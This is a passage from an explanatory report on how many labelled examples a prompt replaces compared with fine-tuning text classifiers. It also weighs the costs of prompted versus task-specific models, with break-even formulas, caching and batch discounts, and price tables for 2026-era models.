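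Here $n(a)$ is the number of labels a version needs to reach accuracy $a$. Suppose the version with the output layer needs 300 labels for 70% accuracy and 900 for 80%, while the prompted version needs 100 and 500. The prompt then saves 200 labels at 70% and 400 at 80%. If $n(a)$ is linear between these two accuracies for both versions, the prompt replaces 300 labels on average.

On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, the prompt was worth about 3,500 labelled examples. It was worth about 750 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, 280 on RTE and 90 on CB. On WiC, the word-meaning test that GPT-3 failed, the prompt hurt performance, and its value was minus 424.

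Le Scao and Rush also replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model had to learn from the labels which name meant "yes". This removed most of the prompt's advantage on CB, which has only 250 training examples, but very little on MNLI, where thousands of labels let the model learn what the names stood for and still benefit from the wording of the question.

Both versions of RoBERTa used training labels, so these figures measure what a prompt adds to fine-tuning. A model given only a zero-shot prompt uses no training labels, so its performance stays the same however many are available. In that case, the prompt replaces as many labels as the trained model needs to match that performance.

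Without demonstrations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly sorted 86.0% of the bank queries from earlier sections. The larger BERT correctly sorted 83.4% after training on 770 labelled queries and 90.0% after 2,310. A straight line between those two points reaches 86.0% at about 1,400 labels, or 18 for each of the 77 classes. Learning curves usually flatten as they rise, so BERT probably needs slightly fewer labels than that.

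The number of labels a prompt replaces depends on both the prompted model and the trained model it is compared with. Qwen3.5-4B got only 68.8% from the class names, so its prompt replaced fewer than 770 labels. The two frozen networks that Casanueva and colleagues combined already got 85.2% with 770 labels, so compared with them, even GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt replaced little more than 770.

### Typed decision models

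Typed decision models, a new kind of model, make these comparisons easier to run. They take a text, a question and a list of options described in words, and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026 as a paid service. Others, such as Laya, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, have publicly downloadable weights.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes how such a model can accept any list of options. It scores every option with the same function, whereas a BERT classifier's output layer fixes the classes in advance. The firm could therefore send the message about the double charge with its four classes, then add "refunds" to the list in the next request and get five probabilities back.

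This is a clean test of zero-shot use. The input contains only the text, an instruction and descriptions of the classes. The model cannot answer outside the listed classes or in a form the scoring program misreads, so the score measures only how well it classifies the text.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's design or training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that Jev was trained on the public test sets, which would make its prompts look more valuable than they are. Jev is also a specialized model, so its results do not show what the strongest general models could do with the same instructions.

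### Labels needed to overtake Jev

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) compared Jev with trained models on five English datasets. They wrote a one-sentence description of each class before running any model. Then they fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, another relative of BERT, on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and, where a dataset had enough, 5,000 labels, and on the full training set. They used five different samples at each size.

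They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels with QLoRA, a low-memory method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Unlike DeBERTa, the tuned Qwen model still received the list of options in its prompt.

The last two columns of the table show how many labels each trained model needed to overtake Jev. A range such as 100–250 means that the lead was not yet clear at 100 labels but was clear at 250, allowing for chance differences between training samples and test texts.

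| Dataset | Classes | Jev, macro-F1 | DeBERTa with all labels, macro-F1 | Labels for DeBERTa | Labels for tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (type of question) | 6 | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to a home assistant) | 64 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
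| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 0.978 | 0.980 | Not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

A prompt replaces more labelled examples when a task has more classes, and Iqbal and colleagues offer two reasons that their data cannot separate. First, more classes leave fewer examples for each, so 2,500 labels are about 833 per class on the three-class tasks but 17 on CLINC150. With 100 labels, 50 of CLINC150's 150 classes have no example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. Second, Jev was already nearly perfect on CLINC150 and poor on hate speech. A program that only weighs words and word pairs overtook Jev on hate speech with 500 to 1,000 labels, but never did on the other four datasets.

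The tuned Qwen model needed far fewer labels because it could already sort examples using the descriptions. Without any tuning it scored 0.939 on CLINC150, and with 100 labels it was less than 3 points behind Jev there and on HWU64. With 2,500 labels, however, it led on CLINC150 by only 0.4 points. Labels and instructions work together here, as they did for Le Scao and Rush, although Qwen3.5-4B is also much larger than DeBERTa.

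The table probably overstates how many labels a prompt replaces on HWU64 and CLINC150. Iqbal and colleagues split the classes into groups and gave each model only the 18 to 22 options in the right group, so the correct answer was always on the list. A real system would first have to find the group. When they added a simple program to do that, it picked a group without the right class for 6 to 7% of the texts, and every model lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy. Choosing among all 150 classes at once would also be harder for a zero-shot model.

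The firm's four-class task most resembles the three of these tasks that have three to six classes. If the resemblance holds, the firm's prompt would replace between a hundred and a few thousand labelled examples.

### The same question in other domains

Brom and Weigang asked the slightly easier question of how many labels a trained model needs to be at most 2 points less accurate than Jev. Their trained model was Laya, fine-tuned on 250 to 8,000 labels.

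| Task | Options per text | Labels needed to come within 2 points of Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Mood of tweets about finance | 3 | 250 |
| Real or fake news in Portuguese | 2 | 250 |
| Requests to an assistant in Portuguese | 5 | 4,000 |
| Topic of news headlines | 5 | 8,000 |
| Truth of political claims (LIAR2) | 6 | Not reached |

The range is as wide as in the other study, even though no text here has more than six options, so the number of options cannot fully explain it. However, the options for headlines and requests changed from text to text and came from much longer lists of classes.

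The result with 250 labels for fake news is less impressive than it looks. Fine-tuned Laya reached an accuracy of 0.981 against Jev's 0.716, but removing the punctuation from the texts lowered Laya's accuracy by 34 points. The fake articles in the collection contained more quotation marks, exclamation marks and full stops, and a classifier that used only such surface features and no words got 81% right. Brown and colleagues had warned about accidental regularities of this kind. Laya still reached 0.931 on text without punctuation or capitals when it had trained on such text, so it did learn something about the wording from the labels. The zero-shot model had no labelled examples from which to learn the punctuation pattern. A test set from the same source contains the same pattern, so it doesn't reveal this difference between the models.

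On LIAR2, the prompt was not overtaken by fine-tuning on 8,000 labelled examples, but only because no method worked. Fine-tuned Laya got 32% right, compared with 28.5% for always answering "false". A short claim on its own often doesn't contain enough information to judge whether it is true, and more labels cannot supply that information.

### Rows in a table

Much of the data organisations want to classify is in tables, where each row might describe a loan or a patient. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, tested language models on such data with a benchmark called TabLens. They turned each row into text, added the column names and a description of the task, and asked the models for one of two answers. They compared these models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialist model for tables that also keeps its weights fixed but needs labelled rows in its input.

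The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive row above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 32 real datasets, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.712 and Qwen3-14B 0.714 without any labelled rows, while TabPFN-3 Plus averaged 0.753 with 16. (These figures are from the paper's text. Its summary table gives 0.722 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.732 for TabPFN-3 Plus.) So the prompt replaced at most about 16 labels. With more labels, TabPFN-3 Plus improved further, from 0.772 with 16 rows to 0.845 with 64 on the 24 older datasets.

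Sixteen labels is far fewer than the thousands in the text studies, probably because a language model gets less information from numbers in a table than from sentences. Much of the value comes from the column names. When Grushina and colleagues replaced them with placeholders and left out the task description, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by about 0.10. On tables that included free text, such as product reviews or job descriptions, zero-shot prompting did much better than the specialist models. Using only the text columns, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.687 with no labelled rows, while TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.539 with 16.

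Old public datasets may be in a model's training text, which would make a prompt look more useful than it is. Eight of the 32 datasets came out after October 2024, too late for four of the five language models to have trained on them. All the models scored 0.05 to 0.08 lower on these. But TabPFN-3 Plus fell just as far, and it is unlikely to have memorised the older datasets because its developers pretrained it on artificial tables. GLM-4.7 Flash, which is recent enough to have trained on the new datasets, also scored lower on them. These results suggest that the new datasets are harder, although eight datasets are too few to rule out a small effect of memorisation.

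### Where trained models still win

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, used 5,072 answers from a German survey panel whose members had explained why they take part. Two researchers had sorted the answers into 22 categories, such as interest, money and a wish to help science. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 with one demonstration per category. After fine-tuning on 4,048 of the answers it reached 0.87, a gain of 16 points. An older kind of classifier, a support vector machine, had also beaten the few-shot prompt on this material, with a median F1 across the categories of 0.83 against 0.72.

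Von der Heyde and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on the 1,024 answers not used for training and the prompted models on all 5,072, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of 16 points. The study used only one size of training set, so it shows that the prompt replaced fewer than 4,048 labels but not how many fewer.

Most of the gain came from leftover categories, which the prompted models had also handled badly on the terrorism database. The human coders had put answers like "???" and "don't know" under "no reason", but GPT-4o often returned no category for them. A typed decision model would at least have had to pick one. Fine-tuning fixed nearly all of these cases, leaving only four answers in the test set without a category.

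*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models, used zero-shot, with fine-tuned relatives of BERT on texts in Bosnian, Croatian, Macedonian, Serbian, Slovenian and English. For the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, most of the language models matched or beat a classifier trained on 13,000 labelled sentences. For the genre of web pages and the topic of news articles and speeches, the fine-tuned classifiers beat most of the language models. Averaged over all the test sets, GPT-5 and GPT-4o still ranked slightly ahead of the fine-tuned classifiers.

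Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that genres and topics follow particular guidelines, which a model learns from labels. The German results could be explained in much the same way. Part of the trained models' lead on genre may come from the test sets, which had only 80 texts in each South Slavic language and left out many of the difficult texts.

The sentiment prompt may have replaced far fewer than 13,000 labels, because the trained classifier might have been almost as good with 2,000. Finding out would require a learning curve.

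### Labels hidden in the choice of prompt

Many published prompts also used more labels than they appear to. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers often try several wordings, score each on a large set of labelled examples and report the best. A prompt with five demonstrations can therefore depend on hundreds of labels. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned" few-shot learning, and reserve "true" few-shot learning for cases where the researcher has only the five labelled examples.

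The experiment measured the difference on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 wordings for each, and on nine models ranging from a small GPT-2 to GPT-3. The researchers tried to choose the best wording using only five labelled examples. One method held out each example in turn, put the other four in the prompt, and measured the probability the model gave to the held-out example's correct answer.

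The wordings chosen in this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best one. They closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best, and about a quarter of the time the chosen wording was roughly 13 points worse than average. For the largest GPT-3, the method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

Perez and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison gives the trained model as many labels as the prompt used in total, counting both the demonstrations and the examples for choosing among prompts. If the firm picks a four-shot prompt with the help of 250 labelled messages, it has used 254 labels, and DeBERTa needed no more than 250 to overtake Jev on hate speech. Zero-shot prompts can also use labels without appearing to, as they do whenever someone rewrites a definition after reading a model's errors on labelled texts, which Tai and Li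 did.

A badly chosen prompt hurts performance less on newer models, but it still matters to count the labelled examples used to choose a prompt when measuring how many it replaces.

Trained models can also use labels that aren't counted in their training set. Iqbal and colleagues chose DeBERTa's settings with a separate labelled set, which had 1,921 texts for hate speech, even when the model trained on only 100. They reran the experiment with these labels counted in the total, so a model with 100 labels trained on 80 and used 20 to choose its settings. On financial sentiment, DeBERTa's macro-F1 with 100 labels fell from 64.3 to 51.0 out of 100. DeBERTa's ranges in the table stayed the same, but tuned Qwen now only matched Jev on CLINC150 instead of overtaking it. Jev had no such extra labels, because its class descriptions were final before the first test.

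### The labels that testing needs

The firm still has to test its prompt, because the model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether its answers are right. On hate speech, Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9 for 45.5% of the texts, but only 67.4% of those answers were right.

How many test labels the firm needs depends on what it wants to promise. Brom and Weigang give the smallest number that can support a statement like "95% of these answers are correct". Suppose the firm assumes nothing about the accuracy beforehand, treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It then checks $n$ randomly chosen answers and finds all of them correct. The probability that the true accuracy is still below a target $\alpha$ is

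$$P(\text{accuracy} < \alpha) = \alpha^{\,n+1}$$

For a target of 95%, this falls below 5% at $n = 58$, because $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048. A single wrong answer raises the number considerably:

| Target accuracy | Test labels needed if every answer is right | If one answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58 | 92 |
| 99% | 298 | 472 |
| 99.5% | 597 | 946 |

These are minimums for one group of answers, and several things raise the total. The firm may want to use the model's answer without review only when its probability is above a threshold, and send the other messages to staff. The minimum then applies to the answers above the threshold. If those are 80% of all messages, the firm needs about 373 labelled messages to get 298 of them.

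Brom and Weigang found that choosing the lowest threshold at which the labelled sample reaches the target accuracy missed that target too often in 147 of 190 tests. This happens because a sample that just reaches the target overestimates the model's accuracy about half the time. Rules that require a margin for chance met the target far more reliably, but the model decided fewer messages alone.

Promising a level of accuracy for each class requires a separate count of labelled messages for each. Staff can check the messages the model labels as cancellations by reading only those. To find the cancellations it misses, they have to read messages at random, and at the earlier rate of 2% they would need to read about 2,900 to collect 58 cancellations.

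The labelled sample also has to resemble the messages that will arrive. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English requests so that 95% of the accepted answers would be correct. When they applied it to the same requests in 51 other languages and regional versions, the accepted answers reached that accuracy in only 8. Ordinary typing errors also brought accuracy below the target in most of their tests with noisy text. A firm that serves customers in three languages therefore needs a test set in each.

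On Iqbal and colleagues' two three-class tasks, the prompt replaced at most 500 training labels, and the firm would need several hundred labels for testing with either method. For such a task, the firm might have to label 600 messages to train a model, compared with 300 to use a prompt. With 64 or 150 classes, training could require several thousand more labels than prompting.

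## What a deployment costs with and without a task-specific model

With a prompt, the firm doesn't need most of the training labels, but it pays for the prompt's tokens with every message. With a trained model, it spends most of the money before the first message arrives, and each message costs very little. Which is cheaper overall depends mainly on the number of messages.

### Fixed costs and costs per use

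The fixed cost $F$ of a system covers labels, training, engineering and testing. Each use then adds a cost $c$, so $N$ uses cost $F + Nc$ in total. For a prompted call, the provider charges separately for the tokens that the model reads and the tokens that it writes:

$$c_{\text{prompted}} = t_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $t$ is a number of tokens and $p$ is the price of one token. Output tokens usually cost four or five times as much as input tokens. Adding $k$ demonstrations of $t_d$ tokens each raises the cost of every call by $k\, t_d\, p_{\text{in}}$.

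For a trained model that the firm runs itself, the cost per use is the hourly cost of the computer divided by the number of texts it handles in an hour. The two totals are equal at the break-even volume

$$N^* = \frac{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{prompted}}}{c_{\text{prompted}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

If training costs $300 more than writing a prompt, and each use of the trained model saves a tenth of a cent, the trained model becomes cheaper overall after 300,000 uses. Costs that both systems share, such as the labels for a final test, don't affect the comparison. If the prompted call costs less than running the trained model, the trained model never becomes cheaper overall.

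### Sorting reports of head scans

Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, priced a hospital task with and without a task-specific model. The model had to read radiologists' free-text head scan reports that mentioned bleeding inside the skull, and mark the bleeding as acute, subacute, chronic or a mixture of old and new.

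On 100 reports labelled by radiologists, GPT-4o with a zero-shot prompt had a macro-F1 of 0.850. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, scored 0.845 after fine-tuning on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had labelled, and 0.667 without fine-tuning. The scores are rough because the test set contained only five subacute and six chronic cases, but there is no sign that the fine-tuned Gemma was worse than GPT-4o.

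An average GPT-4o call had 808 input tokens and 42 output tokens. At $2.50 and $10 per million tokens, it cost $0.00202 + $0.00042 = $0.00244. For Gemma, Mansuri and colleagues spread the price of an $8,000 graphics card over three years of 4,000 hours each, or $0.67 an hour, and added 4 cents an hour for electricity. They estimated from published benchmarks that the card would handle 4,500 reports an hour, so each report would cost $0.00016.

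The fixed cost was $6.05, made up of $4.88 for GPT-4o's 2,000 labels and $1.17 for 1.65 hours of training. Dividing this by the saving per report, $0.00244 − $0.00016, gives a break-even volume of about 2,650 reports. Over three years that is about 900 reports a year, which a busy hospital would easily exceed.

### What the six dollars leave out

The break-even volume is so low because the $6 covers almost none of what such a project normally costs. The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time, except in the last row, which also keeps the human labels from the row above.

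| Assumption | Extra fixed cost of the trained model | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $6 | 2,650 |
| The hospital pays for all 20 training runs in the study | $72 | 32,000 |
| The trained model takes one more week of engineering, at an assumed $3,000 | $3,006 | 1.3 million |
| The card serves this task alone | $8,005 | 3.3 million |
| People write the 2,000 training labels, at an assumed $1 each | $2,001 | 880,000 |
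| The same, with ten demonstrations of an assumed 500 tokens in every GPT-4o prompt | $2,001 | 135,000 |

The published figure holds only if other work fills the card for the rest of its 12,000 hours. If the card serves only this task, its whole price becomes a fixed cost, and each report adds only a thousandth of a cent in electricity. Gemma would process the 3.3 million reports in about 730 hours, so the hospital would mostly be paying for an idle machine. It could avoid much of this cost by renting a card by the hour or buying a cheaper one. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that the model fits on a consumer card.

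Ten demonstrations make each GPT-4o call about six times as expensive, because they add 5,000 input tokens to an 808-token prompt. This extra cost favours the trained model only if the demonstrations improve accuracy enough to be worth including, and they often don't.

The labelling cost of $4.88 is probably also too low. The training set had 500 reports for each of the four classes, but only 5 of the 81 reports with bleeding in the test set were subacute. If that share is typical, GPT-4o would have to label about 8,100 reports to find 500 subacute ones. That would cost about $20 and raise the break-even volume to about 9,000.

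Computing power seldom makes a trained model expensive. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) counted the arithmetic operations that prompted and fine-tuned models used on tasks in Maltese. Fine-tuning BERTu, a Maltese relative of BERT with 126 million weights, took an average of 15,400 trillion operations, and using it took 0.03 trillion per text. Aya-101, a prompted model with 13 billion weights, took 5.84 trillion per text. Counting only computation, BERTu breaks even with Aya-101 after about 2,650 texts. Labels and people's time push the break-even point into the hundreds of thousands of texts.

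### The fixed cost of a good prompt

Prompts have fixed costs too, because someone has to write them and compare versions on labelled examples. Programs can do part of this. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, studied a method in which one model proposes edits to a prompt and another tests each edited prompt. The cost is roughly

$$C = (K N_{\text{val}} + 2Ab)\, c_{\text{answer}} + A\, c_{\text{edit}}$$

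where $A$ is the number of edits tried, $2b$ the number of calls in a quick check of each edit, and $K$ the number of edits that pass it and go on to the full set of $N_{\text{val}}$ labelled examples. Suppose the method tries 30 edits, checks each with six calls, and tests the 8 survivors on 250 reports. That takes 2,180 calls, or $5.32 at GPT-4o's price for the head scans. If each edit costs 10 cents, the total is about $8.

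The 250 labelled reports would cost $250 at $1 each, so labels are the main fixed cost here as well. A trained model usually needs a similar set for choosing its settings, in which case this cost is largely the same with either approach.

Testing prompts used more than 96% of the tokens in these searches, so Oved and colleagues ran the tests on the cheapest model and used the resulting prompt on a stronger one. This search cost 5.6 to 54 times less than one run entirely on the stronger model, and in 36 of 48 comparisons its prompt did at least as well. But its prompts were typically about 1.3 times as long, which adds to the cost of every call.

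### What the same call costs in late 2026

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its price is no longer a good guide. The next table shows the cost of the same call, with 808 input and 42 output tokens, on newer models at the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list. The last column is based on $2,000 of human labels for the trained Gemma and a running cost of $0.00016 per report.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One million reports | Break-even volume |
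|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $102 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2,036 | 1.1 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $4,072 | 510,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $8,144 | 250,000 |

With the cheapest models, the prompted call costs less than Gemma's hardware and electricity, so Gemma never pays for itself, even if the labels are free. This holds only if Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna sorts the reports as well as GPT-4o did, but Mansuri and colleagues tested neither model.

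Reasoning can also change which model is cheaper. Google's listed output price also covers reasoning tokens. If Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 300 tokens of reasoning for each report, a call would cost $0.00025 instead of $0.00010, and Gemma would again be cheaper to run.

A much smaller trained model could also cost less than the cheapest prompt. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri et al., 2026) describes a RoBERTa-based classifier at Walmart that sorted 10,000 survey answers in 12 minutes, or 50,000 an hour. At the hourly cost of the card in the Gemma calculation, that is $0.000014 per text. With $2,000 of human labels, the classifier would become cheaper than Claude Haiku 5.5 on the head scans after about 23 million reports. The real break-even point is probably higher, since survey answers tend to be shorter than radiology reports.

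Typed decision models such as Jev are another cheap way to use zero-shot prompts. Brom and Weigang cite a claim-checking test in which a frontier language model cost 187 times as much as Jev.

Renting a fine-tuned model from a large provider has become harder. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and will let existing users continue for only some months. Its fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. A head-scan call on it would cost about eight times as much as on GPT-6 Luna, not counting training. A firm that wants its own model now mostly has to start from open weights.

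### Discounts for work that can wait

Providers charge half price for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and accepts a delay. Anthropic's discount applies to both input and output tokens, which lowers the cost of a million head-scan reports on Claude Haiku 5.5 to $51. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $1 and $5 in batches instead of $2 and $10. Google offered the same discount in May 2026.

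Batch processing suits a hospital labeling its archive, but not a firm that must route urgent complaints immediately. Halving the price of a prompted call roughly doubles the break-even volume. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that volume at 1,900 reports a year with GPT-4o in batches, instead of 900.

### Discounts for repeated text

When every call includes the same instruction and demonstrations, the provider repeats the computation for them. Prompt caching avoids this by storing the intermediate values the model computed for the start of the prompt, so that a later prompt beginning with exactly the same tokens can reuse them.

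For its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the opening text of a prompt for at least 30 minutes, and at most a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If ten requests share the same opening during that time, the opening costs at most 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of reading it once, instead of 10 times.

Prompt caching makes fixed demonstrations much cheaper. Ten demonstrations of 500 tokens each raise the cost of a head-scan call on Claude Haiku 5.5 from $0.00010 to $0.00060, or to $0.00015 if the provider reads them from the cache at $0.01 per million tokens.

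The discount comes with conditions that affect how to write a prompt:

- The repeated text has to come first. A date or customer name at the top of the prompt prevents reuse of everything after it, so the new message belongs at the end.
- The repeated text has to be long enough. OpenAI's minimum is 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models, more than the whole 808-token prompt for the head scans. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives minimums of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model.
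- Requests have to arrive often enough. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, stored text lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it for free. A firm that gets one message every ten minutes would pay the 1.25 rate every time, which is worse than not caching. Storing the text for an hour costs twice the normal input price and pays off after two reuses.

Demonstrations chosen separately for each message also lose the discount, because the prompt changes every time. At a tenth of the normal price, fifty fixed demonstrations cost about as much to read as five chosen for their similarity to the new message. The discount matters most when the demonstrations are long.

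Because of the minimum length, a longer prompt can also be cheaper than a shorter one. Suppose the firm sends a 300-token instruction with each of 100 messages in quick succession. The instruction is too short to store, so the firm pays for 30,000 tokens. If the firm adds demonstrations until the fixed part reaches 1,024 tokens, it pays for one write and 99 reads, which together cost as much as about 11,400 ordinary tokens.

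### How far prices have fallen

Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of that. OpenAI charged $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna earlier in 2026 and now charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Prices of the larger models have fallen less. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20.

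The price of a given level of ability has fallen at least this fast if each model is at least as good as the one it replaced. List prices don't show whether that is true for any particular task, and a newer model may use more tokens to reach its answer.

A fixed workload is a better way to compare prices over a longer period. Mathur and colleagues paid about $4.00 to sort 10,000 survey answers with GPT-3.5, a model from the first year of ChatGPT, using three short demonstrations and 20 answers in each prompt. Each prompt took about 1,260 input tokens and 1,050 output tokens. The same 500 prompts would cost about $0.32 on Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, a twelfth as much.

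Falling prices weaken the case for training a model because the savings depend on the future price of prompting. Suppose a hospital sorts 300,000 reports a year and spends $2,001 on human labels and training for Gemma. At GPT-4o's price, the trained model would save $2,054 over three years, just enough to cover that expense. If the price of a prompted call halved each year, the savings would be only $1,139, less than the hospital spent. The savings would not cover the $3,000 week of engineering in either case.

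### A large model as the labeller

Labels from people are the largest item in many of these calculations, and a large model can write labels for a small one. The usual steps are:

1. Write a prompt for the large model and test it on a few hundred texts that people have labelled.
2. Run it on a few thousand real texts from the task, and keep its answers as labels.
3. Fine-tune a small model on those labels.
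4. Test the small model on the texts that people labelled, and use it if it comes close enough to the large one.

This is what Mansuri and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Gemma. The labelling cost is then $n\, c_{\text{prompted}}$ for $n$ texts, so with a training cost of $T$ the break-even volume becomes

$$N^* = \frac{n\, c_{\text{prompted}} + T}{c_{\text{prompted}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

When the small model is very cheap to run, the break-even volume is little more than $n$, plus a few hundred uses to recover the cost of training. For the head scans, 2,000 labelled reports give a break-even volume of 2,650. A firm that already prompts the large model has paid for its answers, so it could save them and later train a small model on them at no extra labelling cost. Gemma would then recover its $1.17 training cost after only about 510 more reports.

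The small model copies the large one's mistakes. GPT-4o was poor at recognising chronic bleeding, with an F1 of 0.480, and the fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.462 on the same class. Mansuri and colleagues say both models confused it with other dark areas on the scans, such as old strokes. If a firm's rules differ from the usual meaning of its classes, the large model's misreading would pass to the small one, so the firm should correct the prompt before labelling thousands of texts.

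The training texts also need to be real. Mansuri and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 artificial reports, with three real ones as examples for each, and trained two more versions of Gemma on them. These scored 0.645 and 0.635, slightly worse than Gemma with no fine-tuning. Writing the artificial reports cost $33, nearly seven times as much as labelling the real ones.

The training method matters less than the data, but it still affects the cost. A version of Gemma with a classification layer took almost 14 hours to train on the real reports and scored 0.792. The version that learned to write its answer as text took 1 hour 39 minutes and scored 0.845.

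A firm can also keep both models. At Walmart, Mathur and colleagues used the trained classifier first and sent a text to GPT-3.5 only if the classifier's confidence was below 0.5. If the small model passes on a share $q$ of the texts, the average cost is

$$c = c_{\text{small}} + q\, c_{\text{large}}$$

Combining the classifier with GPT-3.5 raised F1 from the classifier's 96% to 97.5%, at 4.4% of the inference cost of GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-3.5 was much worse than the classifier overall but apparently did better on the texts the classifier was unsure about.

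### The cost of mistakes

Systems compared on price often differ in accuracy. Walmart's classifier was trained on 21,000 survey answers in 16 classes, and human labelling for the project cost an estimated $11,000. GPT-3.5 sorted 10,000 answers for $16 without any training labels, but its F1 was 79%, against 96% for the classifier.

On price alone, the classifier would break even after nearly 7 million answers. Mistakes raise the cost per use by the share of wrong answers times the cost of one mistake. Suppose the F1 scores correspond to about 21 mistakes per 100 answers for GPT-3.5 and 4 for the classifier, and each mistake takes 50 cents of staff time to fix. The classifier then saves 0.17 × $0.50 = $0.085 of staff time per answer, over fifty times the price of the GPT-3.5 call, and breaks even after about 127,000 answers.

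A current model would probably close much of this gap. But in 42% of the GPT-3.5 errors that Mathur and colleagues examined, the model chose a more general class than Walmart's own label. For example, it put an answer asking for information on hours under communication instead of shifts. A stronger model could easily do the same unless the prompt explained the distinction.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between two prompted models. Sorting a head-scan report costs $0.0019 more on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Haiku 5.5. If a mistake costs 50 cents, Sonnet is worth using when it makes at least one fewer mistake per 260 reports.

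### Volumes and numbers of tasks

The firm with four classes needs fewer labels than Walmart did. By the estimate in the previous section, it might label 600 messages to train a model and 300 to use a prompt, so at $1 a label, training costs $300 more. Suppose its prompt, with a definition of each class, is 400 input tokens long and each answer is 5 tokens. The table gives the break-even volume on the assumption, generous to the trained model, that it costs nothing to run.

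| Model that receives the prompt | 1,000 messages | Break-even, labels only | Break-even with a $3,000 week of extra engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.04 | 7.1 million | 78 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.85 | 350,000 | 3.9 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $3.40 | 88,000 | 970,000 |

At 1,000 messages a day, the firm would take 19 years to recover the cost of the labels if the cheapest models sort its messages well enough. It would take about a year if it needed Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three months if it needed Claude Fable 5.2. Including the cost of the extra week of engineering makes each period eleven times longer.

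Each new task needs its own labels, so spreading the same messages over many tasks favours prompting. Suppose the firm spends about $310 a year to handle 365,000 messages with Claude Sonnet 5.5. If all the messages belong to one task, $300 of extra labels pays for itself in about a year. If they are split equally among 20 tasks, the extra labels cost $6,000 and take about 19 years to pay for themselves.

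Hardware works in the opposite direction, because several trained models can share a card. With a hardware cost $H$ and $m$ tasks that each need an extra fixed cost $\Delta F$, the total volume at which training pays is

$$V^* = \frac{H + m\,\Delta F}{c_{\text{prompted}} - c_{\text{trained}}}$$

With the $8,000 card, $2,000 of human labels per task and GPT-4o's price for the head scans, one task breaks even at 4.1 million reports. Ten tasks break even at 11.5 million in total, or about 1.2 million each. If a large model writes the labels for about $6 per task, ten tasks break even at 3.3 million in total, about the same as one task labeled this way. The number of tasks then hardly affects the break-even total, and the main extra cost of having many models is maintaining them.

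If people write the labels, prompting is usually cheapest below about 100,000 uses per task, even with the most expensive current models. It stays cheapest into the millions of uses when a cheap model is accurate enough. Training a task-specific model pays off at lower volumes when the labels already exist, when a large model can write them, or when the trained model makes clearly fewer costly mistakes. In those cases, a few thousand uses can be enough to justify training if the firm already has the hardware and someone who knows how to train the model.

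## What changes when one model serves many tasks

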